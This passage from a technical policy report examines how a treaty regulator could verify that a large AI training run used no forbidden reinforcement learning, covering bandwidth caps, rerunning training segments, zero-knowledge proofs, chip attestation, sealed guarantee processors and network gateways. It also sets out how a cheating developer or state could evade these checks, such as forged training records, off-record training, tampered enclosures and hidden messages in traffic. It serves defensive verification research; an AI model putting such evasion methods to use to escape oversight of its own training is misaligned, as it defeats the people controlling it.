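If the saving does carry over, each delivery of the example model would be 6 to 10 gigabytes, too small to trigger a monitor set to flag hundreds of gigabytes. A lower threshold could still catch it at a site that handles only text. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 128 chips reading prompts at full speed take in about 85 kilobytes a second, or 51 megabytes in ten minutes, which is less than a hundredth of a 6-gigabyte delivery. But few large sites handle only text, and many keep users' earlier conversations in separate storage. *DualPath* (2026) describes a standard NVIDIA cluster in which each eight-chip server has a storage connection of up to 400 gigabits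 a second. At that speed, a 6-gigabyte delivery would take about an eighth of a second.

### Limiting the bandwidth between chips

A treaty could restrict network traffic instead of monitoring it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes two designs. The first gives a fixed group of chips, called a pod, fast connections to each other and very slow connections to anything outside. The second sets an adjustable cap on the number of connected chips or on their total bandwidth. Either could in principle let a site serve users while preventing it from joining a large training run.

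Scher and Thiergart worked out what a limit might be for pods of 128 chips, using Llama 3.1 with its 405 billion weights:

- Ordinary training across pods sends about 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds in each direction, or 131 gigabytes a second.
- If better methods let pods exchange data a hundred times less often and compress it a hundredfold, training needs about 13 megabytes a second.
- Inference needs about 85 kilobytes a second.

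Scher and Thiergart suggest a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) a second, which leaves room for text but would slow even efficient distributed training about a hundredfold. Their figures are illustrative, and progress in distributed training could reduce the bandwidth it needs. For this reason, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) doubts that such limits would stay useful for long. Miahi and Belilovsky have already cut the traffic between training sites more than a hundredfold in reinforcement learning, but Scher and Thiergart allowed for a ten-thousandfold reduction.

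The cap is much less effective against RL than against pretraining. At 125 kilobytes a second, a 6-gigabyte delivery of new weights would take about 13 hours. Xiaomi's RL stage for MiMo-V2.6-Pro had only 30 steps, and 30 such deliveries would take 17 days. Steps that large would probably change more than 1% of the weights, so the real time could be several times longer, but still weeks or months. A single pod could also do all the work without sending anything outside. Its 128 chips have about 10,000 gigabytes of memory, twice what ordinary training of the example model needs, and could complete the scaled-up R1 effort in about 13 months.

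This partial protection would place a heavy burden on an honest operator. Loading Llama 3.1 through the capped connection would take 75 days, so Scher and Thiergart propose a physical switch that restores full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. Inspectors would have to supervise each full-speed period, since new weights could pass through as easily as permitted ones. The operator could not fetch long conversations from outside storage at a useful speed, and images and video would need a higher cap. Each pod might also need a metal enclosure to block hidden radio links. The equipment is easy to change, so the limit is simple to adjust, but a government that leaves the treaty could remove it just as easily.

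Such a cap could not apply between the chips of the example run, because predictive training needs fast connections. A limit on data leaving the cluster would interfere far less with honest training. An honest developer that stores its checkpoints on site has little to send out during the 146 days except logs, whereas anyone generating rollouts elsewhere has to export new weights repeatedly. But this limit would not restrict rollouts generated inside the cluster.

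## Checking the training record by repeating parts of it

Inspectors need evidence from the training run itself, because power and network readings cannot show what a developer trained a model to do. The developer can provide this evidence by keeping a training record, which contains the code, data order, settings and saved checkpoints that someone else would need to repeat parts of the run. An inspector loads one checkpoint, applies the declared method to the declared data, and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

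### How a spot check works

*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for verifying scientists' training runs, describes a simple version of the procedure. The scientist divides the run into segments with a fixed number of steps. For each segment, the scientist saves the weights and the optimiser's internal state at the start, a list of the batches, and the weights at the end. After each epoch (one pass through the data), the scientist hashes the checkpoints into a single string and posts it on a ledger. A random number generated after that, such as the hash of the ledger's next block, determines which segments the verifier reruns. The verifier then measures how far the new weights are from the saved end weights, compared with how far the weights moved during the segment.

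The string must be on the ledger before the draw, while nobody knows which segments will be checked. If the scientist changes a checkpoint after that, the hash will no longer match. An exempt run also needs a verifiable starting point, because a run that started from an existing agent could have a flawless record from then on. The developer should therefore generate the initial weights from a random seed that the regulator knows.

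At 60 million tokens a step, the example run takes about 930,000 steps. If the developer divides it into 10,000 segments, each has about 93 steps, lasts 21 minutes and uses 7,000 chip-hours. A checkpoint that includes the state of the Adam optimiser needs about 12 bytes per weight, or 3.6 terabytes, so all 10,000 would fill 36 petabytes. *SciCheck* saves space by letting the scientist delete the undrawn segments at the end of each epoch. A developer who did this daily would need room for only about 250 terabytes, plus the drawn segments. But inspectors could not then go back to a week that later looked suspicious, so a regulator might reasonably require the developer to keep all 36 petabytes.

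### How many segments to rerun

Suppose the developer altered a fraction f of the segments, and inspectors rerun n segments at random. The chance that they pick at least one altered segment is:

1 − (1 − f)^n

The scaled-up R1 effort would take 1.7% of the example run's chip-hours. If it occupied 170 of the 10,000 segments, 175 reruns would give inspectors a 95% chance of catching at least one of the 170. Those reruns would use 1.2 million chip-hours, about as many as the R1 effort itself. If the developer altered only 20 segments (0.2%), inspectors would need about 1,500 reruns for the same chance, which would use 10.5 million chip-hours, or 15% of the run.

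Shorter segments take much less compute to check. Rerunning 1,500 single steps would take about 110,000 chip-hours and would have the same 95% chance of catching a developer who altered 0.2% of the steps. The developer would then have to commit to the weights after every step, and either store them all or be able to recreate them exactly from the nearest checkpoint.

The formula depends on how many segments the developer altered, not on how much forbidden training they contain. If all the changes are in one segment, 175 reruns have less than a 2% chance of finding it. Inspectors can partly compensate by measuring how far the weights moved in every segment, which requires no reruns, and always checking the segments where they moved most.

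Random checks cannot detect training outside the record. In that case f is zero, so the chance of detection is also zero, however many segments inspectors rerun. A developer could complete the example run honestly, then copy the final weights to another building and start reinforcement learning there. Inspectors can confirm that the model they were given is the one the run produced by checking that its hash matches the last checkpoint's, but they cannot use the record to find out what happened to the copy.

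Inspectors would need separate evidence that the developer's other data centres are not training anything. *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* proposes protocols for getting it without exposing confidential information. They check a data centre for compartmentalization, a property that the paper argues inference naturally has and frontier training cannot have. Sites that only generate rollouts might still pass, since they work much like ordinary inference.

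### How the first versions failed

Hengrui Jia and colleagues introduced this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021) so that people who had trained a model could prove that they had done the work. They were mainly concerned with forgers who wanted credit for training a model while doing less computation than honest training takes. Within months, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) described how to use less computation to forge records that passed the check, although the training in them had never happened. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) judged one of those attacks unlikely to work, but concluded that proof-of-learning was more broken than people thought.

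The original definition of forgery is also too narrow for a treaty, because a government that wants a forbidden agent might spend more on a convincing false record than honest training would cost.

Two proposals in 2023 adapted the idea to regulation. Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they are working on, which inspectors could retrieve later. The developer would have to show which training run produced each snapshot. The snapshots would give inspectors some evidence that does not come from the developer's own files.

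Shavit, Dami Choi and David Duvenaud also developed a statistical check that takes less compute. Language models briefly fit text unusually well just after training on it, so a checkpoint should show this effect for the batches that the developer says came just before it. Liu and Sharma (2026) point out in *Training Witnesses* that this check can confirm that the model saw the declared text but is poor at detecting undeclared additions. A regulator checking an exempt run mainly needs to detect such additions.

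Newer systems leave a forger much less freedom. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), the data, batch order and random seeds are all public before training starts, so nobody can pick data afterwards to fit a false record. Each segment starts where the previous one ended, forming one chain from the agreed initial weights to the delivered model. These measures are not a complete solution. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial reruns as an open problem.

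### Telling rounding errors from cheating

Repeating a training run rarely gives exactly the same weights, even when the developer's record is accurate. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the computer works from left to right, because 100.4 rounds down to 100 both times. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different types of chip add in different orders, and even the same chip can change the order from run to run.

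One solution is to make the chips do their calculations in a fixed order. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) puts the overhead at 1.6% to 8.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. In the example run, that would add 1.1 to 5.8 million chip-hours. The overhead is much higher with tensor parallelism, a common way of dividing each layer among several chips, because the fixed-order settings cut the bandwidth between chips by 64% to 89%. The paper proposes writing new software to avoid this.

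A fixed order still does not guarantee a match, because chips occasionally make silent errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a rate of about one per 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, which would mean roughly 700 to 7,000 errors in the example run. If these errors occurred at random and each one altered the weights, between 7% and 50% of the segments would fail an exact comparison. An honest developer would then fail about 12 to 88 of the 175 checks, even if the reruns had no errors.

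Cankaya notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that a mismatch does not show what caused it, and therefore wants the parties to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations. A sensible first stage would be to rerun the segment one step at a time and find where the results diverge. A single flipped bit should look different from 93 steps of another training method, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues warn that a sophisticated cheat could make deliberate changes look like random errors. They list telling the two apart as an open problem.

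The other solution is to allow small differences and measure how large they are in honest training. OVIG does this for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. Before the provider starts, someone trains honestly for a short time and repeats the work on different chips. Su and colleagues used ten types of chip, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD. Each rerun produces a second version of the final weights. The verifier calculates the gradient from each version on the same batch and compares the two gradients number by number.

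The largest differences between honest runs become the tolerance. It has separate limits for the median difference, the 90th percentile, and so on, and a segment has to stay within all of them, because a single total could hide a large change to a few weights. Su and colleagues compare gradients because some steps in an ordinary weight update, such as clipping, can shrink the traces of a deviation.

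OVIG's limits were set from the first 100 steps of training and tested on the next 3,000. At most 0.433% of honestly run steps failed. At that rate, 1,500 checks of an honest developer would produce six or seven false alarms, so in practice OVIG triples the limits. With the tripled limits, it caught every instance of four common departures from the declared training, such as skipping part of a batch or using lower precision.

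They also simulated a provider who knew the limits and tried to change particular predictions without exceeding them, but none of these manipulations succeeded. For comparison, they tested the older approach from proof-of-learning, which measures the overall distance between the two sets of weights. The table shows how many manipulations succeeded against it.

| Steps in each rerun | BERT-large | Qwen3-4B | ResNet-152 |
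|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0% | 60% |
| 100 | 5% | 13% | 100% |
| 2,000 | 11% | 100% | 100% |

The example run's 93-step segments would be close to the middle row, so this result is a strong reason not to rely on distance alone. Testing the finished model would not have helped much either, because the manipulation changed its overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

OVIG also requires fairly little extra computation and storage. With five verifiers each rerunning 5% of the segments, it adds 14.3% to the computation used for training. Saving checkpoints every 2,000 steps instead of every step reduces storage from about 91 tebibytes to 46 gibibytes. But those figures are for fine-tuning a 25-million-weight part of Qwen3-4B, and the example model is 12,000 times larger than that part. Limits set on one dataset can also work less well on another. In the worst case, limits set on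 mathematical text rejected 1.1% of honest segments from a set of general instructions. A developer who changes the data mixture partway through a run would probably need new limits for each phase.

To deter cheating, OVIG also requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if a check fails. In the example with 5% checks, the deposit is about $493. That may be enough for a small fine-tuning job, but it would not deter a government.

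### Recording every update

Liu and Sharma's Training Witnesses, from September 2026, records every update instead of occasional checkpoints. For each update, it stores short fingerprints of the weights and the optimiser's state before and after, along with hashes of the batch. It signs these entries and links them in a chain so that nobody can remove or replace one unnoticed. It also repeats a random 1% of the updates while training continues.

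The fingerprint of the weights is a projection, which reduces each large table of weights to a much smaller one. Some changes leave the projection unchanged, but Liu and Sharma prove that any such change has to alter many weights at once, which makes it easier to catch by repeating updates. They tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system almost always caught text being added, removed or substituted in amounts that earlier research found large enough to corrupt a model. It also caught attempts to alter a model without changing its fingerprint, unless the effect on the model's behaviour was negligible.

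If the system worked equally well on the example run, it would repeat about 9,300 updates. A violation that covered 300 steps, or little more than an hour of training, would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. With 175 long segments, a violation would have to last two and a half days for the same odds. But a 1% check would catch an RL stage as short as Xiaomi's, which had 30 very large steps, only about 26% of the time.

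Training Witnesses also aims to show that the developer did not use a particular text. This is closer to what an exemption needs, because inspectors want to know that the training data contains no agent transcripts. Liu and Sharma's method can certify this only if the verifier has access to the training data, so a developer who wants to keep the data secret would have to let inspectors use it at a trusted site.

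The system's weakest point is the program that signs the entries. It runs on the trainer's own computer. Its code is disguised, and the system relies on the assumption that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour, copy it out or modify it. That may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of academic models, the system's intended use. For checks between rival states, inspectors would have to replace the program with something they control.

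### Proving a step without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof could make trusted sites unnecessary. It is a short mathematical certificate that a computation followed stated rules, and anyone can check it without seeing the private inputs. The developer could prove that a training step used the committed code and data without revealing either.

*zkDL* (2023) introduced the first such proof for deep learning. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million parameters. The largest demonstrations since then have involved LoRA fine-tuning, not full training. In a November 2026 review, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, Xia, Xu and Wang report that proving one LoRA step takes 122 to 249 seconds for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds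 per step on two to four chips, but the review lists no model size for it.

Proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, which AI chips are not designed for, and because they have to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that the proof of one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model uses 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and fits on an 80-gigabyte chip only by handling one layer at a time.

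If the factor of 1,000 held for full training, proving every step of the example run would take its cluster 400 years. Baker and colleagues estimate that proving full training would take far more computation, about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can reduce this by a factor of about 100,000 by proving only a random sample of the results. The developer would hash intermediate results during training, and separate devices would record the traffic between servers. When an auditor picked a step, the developer would repeat it on ordinary chips and prove that randomly chosen entries in each large table of results were correct. By the same sampling formula, checking 4,605 entries would leave about a 1 in 10^20 chance of missing an error that affects 1% of the table.

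By their figures, proving one training step of a model the size of Llama 3.1 would take 1,024 chips about seven hours, so 175 steps would take about 53 days. They expect the hashing and fixed-order arithmetic to add roughly 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and estimate that a working prototype is about 36 months away. But nobody has produced a proof of this kind for the backward pass of a model with even a million parameters. They call producing one their riskiest milestone and say failure would force them to redesign the protocol. Their design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token), reinforcement learning, or training across several sites.

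Another kind of proof needs less computation and certifies a property of the finished model, not how it was trained. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a developer commits to the weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For 512 tokens, proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds at 13 billion. The proving time does not depend on the length of the training run. But a good score does not show how the model learned to predict, and a model trained partly with reinforcement learning could also achieve one.

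### What the record reveals about the objective

A successful rerun is strong evidence that the declared program, running on the committed batches, produced the next checkpoint. Inspectors can then find the loss function in the program and be fairly confident that the developer used it. The developer deposited the data commitment before the model existed, so a batch that matches it cannot contain text that this model wrote. This rules out ordinary reinforcement learning on the model's own outputs in every segment that passes the check.

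Small details of the loss also matter. Liang and colleagues note that pretraining and instruction tuning use the same loss, but instruction tuning counts only the tokens in the response. If an exempt run switched to counting only responses, inspectors would have good reason to look closely at the data from that point on.

A regulator can't tell from a rerun whether the program is lawful, because if the filed code contains a forbidden reward, the rerun will reproduce its effects. Someone still has to read the code. Liu and Sharma make this easier by capturing the compiled program that performs each update. That program is self-contained, so it can't fetch a user rating or a test score from elsewhere.

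If the exemption allowed a model to learn from its own hypotheses, the record would have to contain more. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline a scheme for reinforcement learning in which the developer would commit to the random seeds used in sampling, so that an auditor could regenerate each piece of text, and to the rule or model that scored it. They suggest starting with fixed rules, such as checking whether a program passes its tests, because a reward model would need its own training record.

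### When the data itself comes from agents

A developer can also follow the declared method exactly but train on a dataset that contains agents' transcripts or reward-filtered answers. This can give the model the effects of RL even though the run includes no RL. Every rerun will match the training record, because the record is accurate.

Inspectors with access to the data could search all of it with a classifier. A classifier with a billion parameters would need about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP to read 56 trillion tokens, about 0.1% of the computing used in the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest that a developer could instead prove that a public classifier flags less than an agreed share of the data, without revealing the text.

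The search would produce many false alarms. Suppose 0.1% of the text consists of agent transcripts, and the classifier catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of everything else. It would flag about 610 billion tokens, of which only 8% would be transcripts. Inspectors could use these results to decide which sources to investigate, but not as proof of a violation. They could also compare hashes to look for transcripts they already have, but this would find only exact copies.

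Filtered answers are much harder to recognise. A correct solution to a maths problem looks the same whether a student wrote it or a program picked it from four attempts by a model. The evidence of filtering is in the rejected attempts and the computing power used to generate them. Suppose 56 billion tokens of the dataset are answers from a model the size of the example model, and one attempt in four passed. The model would have generated 224 billion tokens, which would take about 750,000 chip-hours at 5% utilisation. A complete ledger of the developer's clusters should show that work, unless the developer bought the answers from another company.

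Auditors tracing where the data came from would have to start with its suppliers. They could ask for contracts, web-crawler logs, and the scripts that selected or removed text, then compare samples with copies in independent archives. For text written by a model, they would need that model's training record and the number of outputs the supplier generated and kept. They would need the same information about any model that had written training data for that one, and would probably soon reach a model with no training record.

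Cryptography can enforce rules on training data once someone has labelled the data. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, the proof fails if the developer uses a sample that the data policy does not allow or exceeds a quota. But the proof cannot detect a false label that a supplier has attached to an agent's transcript.

Nobody can reliably label much recent web text, because people post chatbot answers and agent logs without saying where they came from. They also tend to share the ones that worked. To exclude all such text, a regulator would have to limit the dataset to pages that independent archives had saved before capable chatbots existed. The resulting predictor would have almost no information about the years since.

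## Having the hardware certify the run

Inspectors who rerun parts of the training still depend on files that the developer's computers produced. The chips could supply separate evidence by signing statements, called attestations, about the software they ran. An attestation is only as reliable as the secret key that signs it, which is stored in the chip and which the chip's owner is not supposed to be able to read.

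### What a chip can attest

Attestation has four steps.

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a secret key into the chip and records a matching public key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but only the chip can produce one.
2. When the chip starts up, it accepts only firmware (its built-in control software) that the manufacturer has signed. The system hashes each program before running it and stores the hashes where later programs cannot change them.
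3. A verifier sends a random number. The chip puts the number and the stored hashes into a report and signs it. Because the number is new each time, the owner cannot pass off an old report as a current one.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's list of keys and compares the hashes with those of approved programs.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes this arrangement for AI chips, in which a protected area of the server's main processor checks the report. NVIDIA includes attestation in its confidential computing feature, which customers use to run private work on machines they do not own.

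The companies EQTY Lab and Mithril Security have been using this feature to record training, according to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025). In EQTY Lab's design, keys in the processors sign a list of the software loaded at the start, and a temporary key signs the code and data loaded after that. An auditor with the full logs can check each item against its signature.

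The example run would need this to work across 20,000 chips. In April 2025 NVIDIA's version covered only a single server, though the company had suggested that its next generation would go further. A year later, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still judged that governance use would need more research and development. Owners can also run other software without attestation. A certificate therefore covers only the hours it was issued for, and the developer has to account for the remaining chip-hours another way.

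A certificate that a program ran also does not show what the program was optimising. A program that multiplies each passage's gradient by a number in the data file can do either predictive training or reinforcement learning, depending on the file, and its hash is the same either way. The certificate would have to cover the settings and the data as well as the program, and inspectors would still have to read all three.

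### A second processor in a sealed box

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG, would produce a more detailed record. David Dalrymple (known as davidad) devised the concept, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) developed it for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The design would put each AI chip, or a small group of chips, in a sealed enclosure with a simpler chip called a guarantee processor. Everything going into or out of the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, which could also read some of the AI chip's memory.

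The guarantee processor can be much slower than the chip it monitors. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it about as powerful as one of the 192 computing units on an NVIDIA Blackwell chip. It could then recompute about half a per cent of the work, chosen at random, and compare its results with the chip's.

The simpler kind of enclosure is tamper-evident, so inspectors can later see if somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has sensors and reacts to a break-in by erasing its keys or destroying the chip, for instance with a voltage surge. Either kind has to let heat out, and a Blackwell chip gives off up to 1,200 watts.

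During training, the guarantee processors would sign receipts recording each computation's input data, the operations the chips performed on it and the output. They could then combine many receipts into a short claim, for example that the run used less than a certain number of FLOP.

Petrie and colleagues think receipts might in principle show whether a developer trained a model with reinforcement learning, but they describe doing this in practice, particularly without revealing private details, as an open problem. Although they doubt a bare yes or no would be very useful, a reliable one would be very useful for an exemption that depends on the training method.

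### Checking the receipts from the example run

Nobody appears to have published a full procedure for checking a run like this one, but the components that Petrie and Aarne describe suggest how one could work.

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each guarantee processor sets its FLOP counter to zero. Inspectors check that the first receipt contains the hash of the agreed starting weights.
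2. For each of the 930,000 training steps, the processors sign a receipt with the hashes of the old weights, the batch of data, the update program and the new weights. It also records the computing used, about 1.08 × 10^20 FLOP.
3. A checking program confirms that each receipt starts from the weights that the previous one ended with, and that the last hash matches the finished model.
4. The program adds up the FLOP and compares the total with the declared 10^26.
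5. The program traces every batch back to its origin. In an honest run, each one leads to the dataset that the developer committed to in advance.

The fifth step is the one that could reveal reinforcement learning. If the model learned from its own rollouts, some batches would trace back to text the chips had generated from an earlier version of the weights, so the receipts would form a loop from weights to text and back to weights. A lawful method that lets a predictor learn from its own hypotheses would create the same loop, so for those batches the program would also have to trace each reward to fixed data or a fixed model.

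If each chip keeps only a running total of FLOP, some operations can be counted twice. Suppose one chip does 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. The first chip would add the returned total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this by keeping a separate entry for every chip. For 20,000 chips, the list would take up about 600 kilobytes.

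A full log of operations would be much larger. At their rough figure of 10 kilobytes a second per chip, the example run would produce about 2.5 petabytes. That is far less than the 36 petabytes needed to keep all 10,000 checkpoints, but too much for one guarantee processor to analyse, so the processors would have to share the work and summarise the log as they went.

The receipts would not cover text that another cluster produced before the run. Petrie and Aarne would require an auditor to explain outside data, or hold it back for what might have to be months. A delay would stop the developer from sending fresh rollouts through another building, but the developer could still train on a file of older, reward-filtered answers once the delay ended. Petrie and Aarne's FLOP count could also miss work whose results no chip passed on, such as failed attempts at a reasoning problem. Because reinforcement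 learning produces many failed attempts, inspectors would need each chip's total work as well as the total that contributed to the model.

Detailed receipts would also reveal much of the model's design. To keep that private, the devices would have to do the tracing themselves and release only the verdict. Someone would first have to turn the legal definition of a forbidden method into an exact program. If that is impossible, Petrie and colleagues suggest letting a representative of the verifier read the receipts in a controlled room. Petrie and Aarne list detecting reinforcement learning among the harder checks, and allow at least ten person-years for exploring the whole group.

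### New chips, added modules and gateways

Manufacturers could build guarantee processors into new chips, or engineers could add them to existing servers. A third option is to monitor only the cables at the edge of the cluster. The figures for the first two options come from Petrie and Aarne.

| Option | Security | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built into new chips | Highest, because the signals stay inside the chip | Depends on the manufacturer | 3.7 to 7.9 years until the new chips replace the old ones at the frontier |
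| Module added to existing servers | Lower, because the owner may be able to separate it from the chip | $10–100 million to develop, with a goal of adding at most 1–2% to data-centre costs, or 5% where regulation requires it | 2 to 4 years if it fits existing systems easily |
| Gateway at the edge of the cluster | Needs no processor that both sides trust, but does not monitor work inside | A small team for a few months to build a demonstration, with a goal of under 10%, and ideally under 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware | The goal is weeks or months to install |

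If the hardware is an added module, Petrie and Aarne favor putting it in place of the network card, which handles traffic between servers. The network card is already on the main data path, some cloud companies design their own, and it can read the AI chip's memory. The replacement card and the chips would still need to sit inside a sealed enclosure.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gateway that would hash all content entering or leaving a data centre and send the verifier only the hashes. The operator would store the data. If the verifier challenged a hash, the operator would have to produce the matching data for checking at a secure facility and show that the declared work explained it.

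The gateway is meant for clusters that serve customers, but it would suit an exempt run well, because an honest developer has little to send out of a training cluster before exporting the finished weights. It would miss reinforcement learning whose results stayed inside the building, because it does not monitor traffic between the chips. Cankaya and colleagues say taps on the links that carry this traffic could add protection, but Cankaya warns in the later system overview that the links carry so much data that inspectors would probably have to sample it.

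A test of the machines' memory could help find a second model hidden inside the cluster. The verifier fills all the memory with random data, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. A machine that had kept other data would not have room for all the random data, and fetching the missing pieces from another machine would take measurably longer. Cankaya estimates that the test would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a few hundred chips and hours for their disks. Amodo Design, an engineering company, has run early experiments. Nobody has yet shown that timing over a network can tell one server's memory from another's.

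### How far development has got

In January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers estimated in *Secure, Governable Chips* that hardware mechanisms of this kind would take two to five years to develop. That November, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could probably design and test one version of flexHEG in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the largest planned data centres.

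As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly demonstrated a complete flexHEG device. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that takes detailed power measurements. In November 2026, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* reported measurements made with Amodo Design's current sensors on a single NVIDIA H200, including some of training hidden in declared customer service. A guarantee processor could use such measurements, but measuring one chip is much less than producing signed receipts for 20,000. The gateway is still a design. Using a reprogrammed commercial switch, researchers at Rice University have built the most advanced device that Cankaya knows of for removing hidden messages from network traffic.

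Standards and funding are at an early stage too. NIST's *Hardware-Enabled Security* (2026), a draft report from the American standards agency, covers confidential computing for cloud customers. A funding call, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, asks for prototypes that could be in use within one to five years and favours firmware updates and retrofits over new chips. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends a publicly backed research programme like those of DARPA, the American defence research agency. Development spending would be modest for this industry. At 2025 prices the example cluster's chips would cost about $620 million, at least six times what Petrie and Aarne would spend to develop flexHEG.

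The shortest time in the 2024 estimate, two years, has therefore passed without a finished product. An added module could still be ready within the longest, five years, which ends in early 2029, if a well-funded project starts soon. Built-in versions will take longer. If a manufacturer began work now, Petrie and Aarne's figures imply that its new chips would displace the old ones between 2030 and 2034.

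### When the owner attacks the device

A state that owns the chips can spend months in a laboratory trying to break into them. In April 2025 only four devices on sale held the top rating under the American security standard for such hardware, and all four were much smaller than an AI server and produced much less heat. Nobody has publicly broken those four, but researchers broke an older IBM model. Petrie and Aarne conclude that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at an unknown cost per device.

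They reply that a cheating state also has to avoid detection, which is much harder when tampering with hundreds of devices than with one. To fit the scaled-up R1 effort into the 146 days of the example run, a developer would need to tamper with about 340 of the 20,000 chips. If each chip had its own enclosure, examining 175 at random would give inspectors a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 340, the same odds as with 175 reruns. If they recognised only half of the tampered enclosures they examined, their chance of catching the developer would fall to 78%.

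Repairs weaken this defence because they give people a legitimate reason to open enclosures. Meta's Llama 3.1 training run had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 chips, and hardware faults caused most of the unplanned ones. At that rate, the example run would have about 1,600 interruptions. Operators could put spare chips in each enclosure so it can stay shut after a failure, or repair the machines only while inspectors watch.

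### Whose hardware to trust

China has little reason to trust a key that an American company put in a chip, and the United States would have the same doubts about a Chinese one. Inspecting the chip may not resolve these doubts. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers sabotaged a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of its silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Specialists in nuclear arms control have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

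Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the design of the guarantee processor and comparing it with scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest putting three processors from different manufacturers in each device and acting on the majority result. This makes sabotage harder, but the rivals must still agree on what goes inside one sealed box.

Cankaya would have each side bring its own chips instead of relying on shared ones. In the gateway, the verifier's device computes the hashes, and a glass splitter sends the operator a copy of the device's outgoing light. The operator recomputes the hashes and can check that the device is sending nothing else. Both sides can inspect the splitter, which is fused glass fibre with no circuits.

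The gateway also needs random numbers to overwrite parts of network messages where someone could hide information. If one side alone chose the numbers, it could use them to send a hidden message. Each side therefore commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two.

This suits rival states better than a jointly approved chip because neither side has to prove that its electronics are clean. It still needs guards and cameras to make sure no cable bypasses the gateway. The two sides would also need an agreed way to investigate discrepancies between their devices, as they would for failed reruns.

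### Chips that lack the feature

Most chips in use today have no guarantee processor. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) notes that full governance built into the chip is not yet available for most hardware, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that states may have to replace insecure chips.

For declared runs, a regulator could make certified hardware a condition of the exemption. Applying is voluntary, so a developer who wanted to train a very large predictor could pay for the modules or wait for new chips. But this condition would not stop a covert project using old chips and a copy of the finished weights. Petrie and colleagues accept that some people will always have chips outside the system, and limit their claims to the most compute-intensive development.

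### Who could switch the chips off

A device that can certify a computation could also prevent one. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that stop working unless an authority regularly renews a licence. They consider this the only reliable remote off-switch, because an owner could block a stop signal but could not forge a renewal. A government that controlled the licences could shut down a political opponent's company or another country's data centres. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global licensing system would have significant potential for abuse.

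One safeguard would be to require several states to sign every change to the rules. Another is a basic set of permitted uses that nobody can revoke, but then nobody could reliably fix a security flaw in it. Dalrymple originally wanted devices that could never accept an update requiring them to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, now think early versions probably could not guarantee this.

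A regulator needs much less power over the chips to check an exempt run. Devices that only sign receipts give it evidence without letting it shut the chips down, and if a receipt is missing, it can refuse or withdraw the exemption by ordinary legal means. Even updates could be voluntary, since each receipt would show which version of the checking software produced it. Drafters should therefore ask for certification without remote control, which would also make the devices easier for their owners to accept.

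### Combining hardware with other checks

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes several largely independent layers of checks, so that a state would have to defeat all of them to hide a violation. The hardware layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network and sensors such as power meters. If each had a 60% chance of catching a violation and they failed independently, the chance that at least one would catch it would be about 94%. But a government that controls the building could interfere with all three at once, so the actual chance would be lower.

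The same paper predicts that states will be able to get around the hardware layers until research has advanced substantially. The other layers it describes, which rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence work, need little new technology. Petrie and colleagues think early flexHEG devices will probably need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of each device's location and owner.

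## Sending inspectors without exposing secrets

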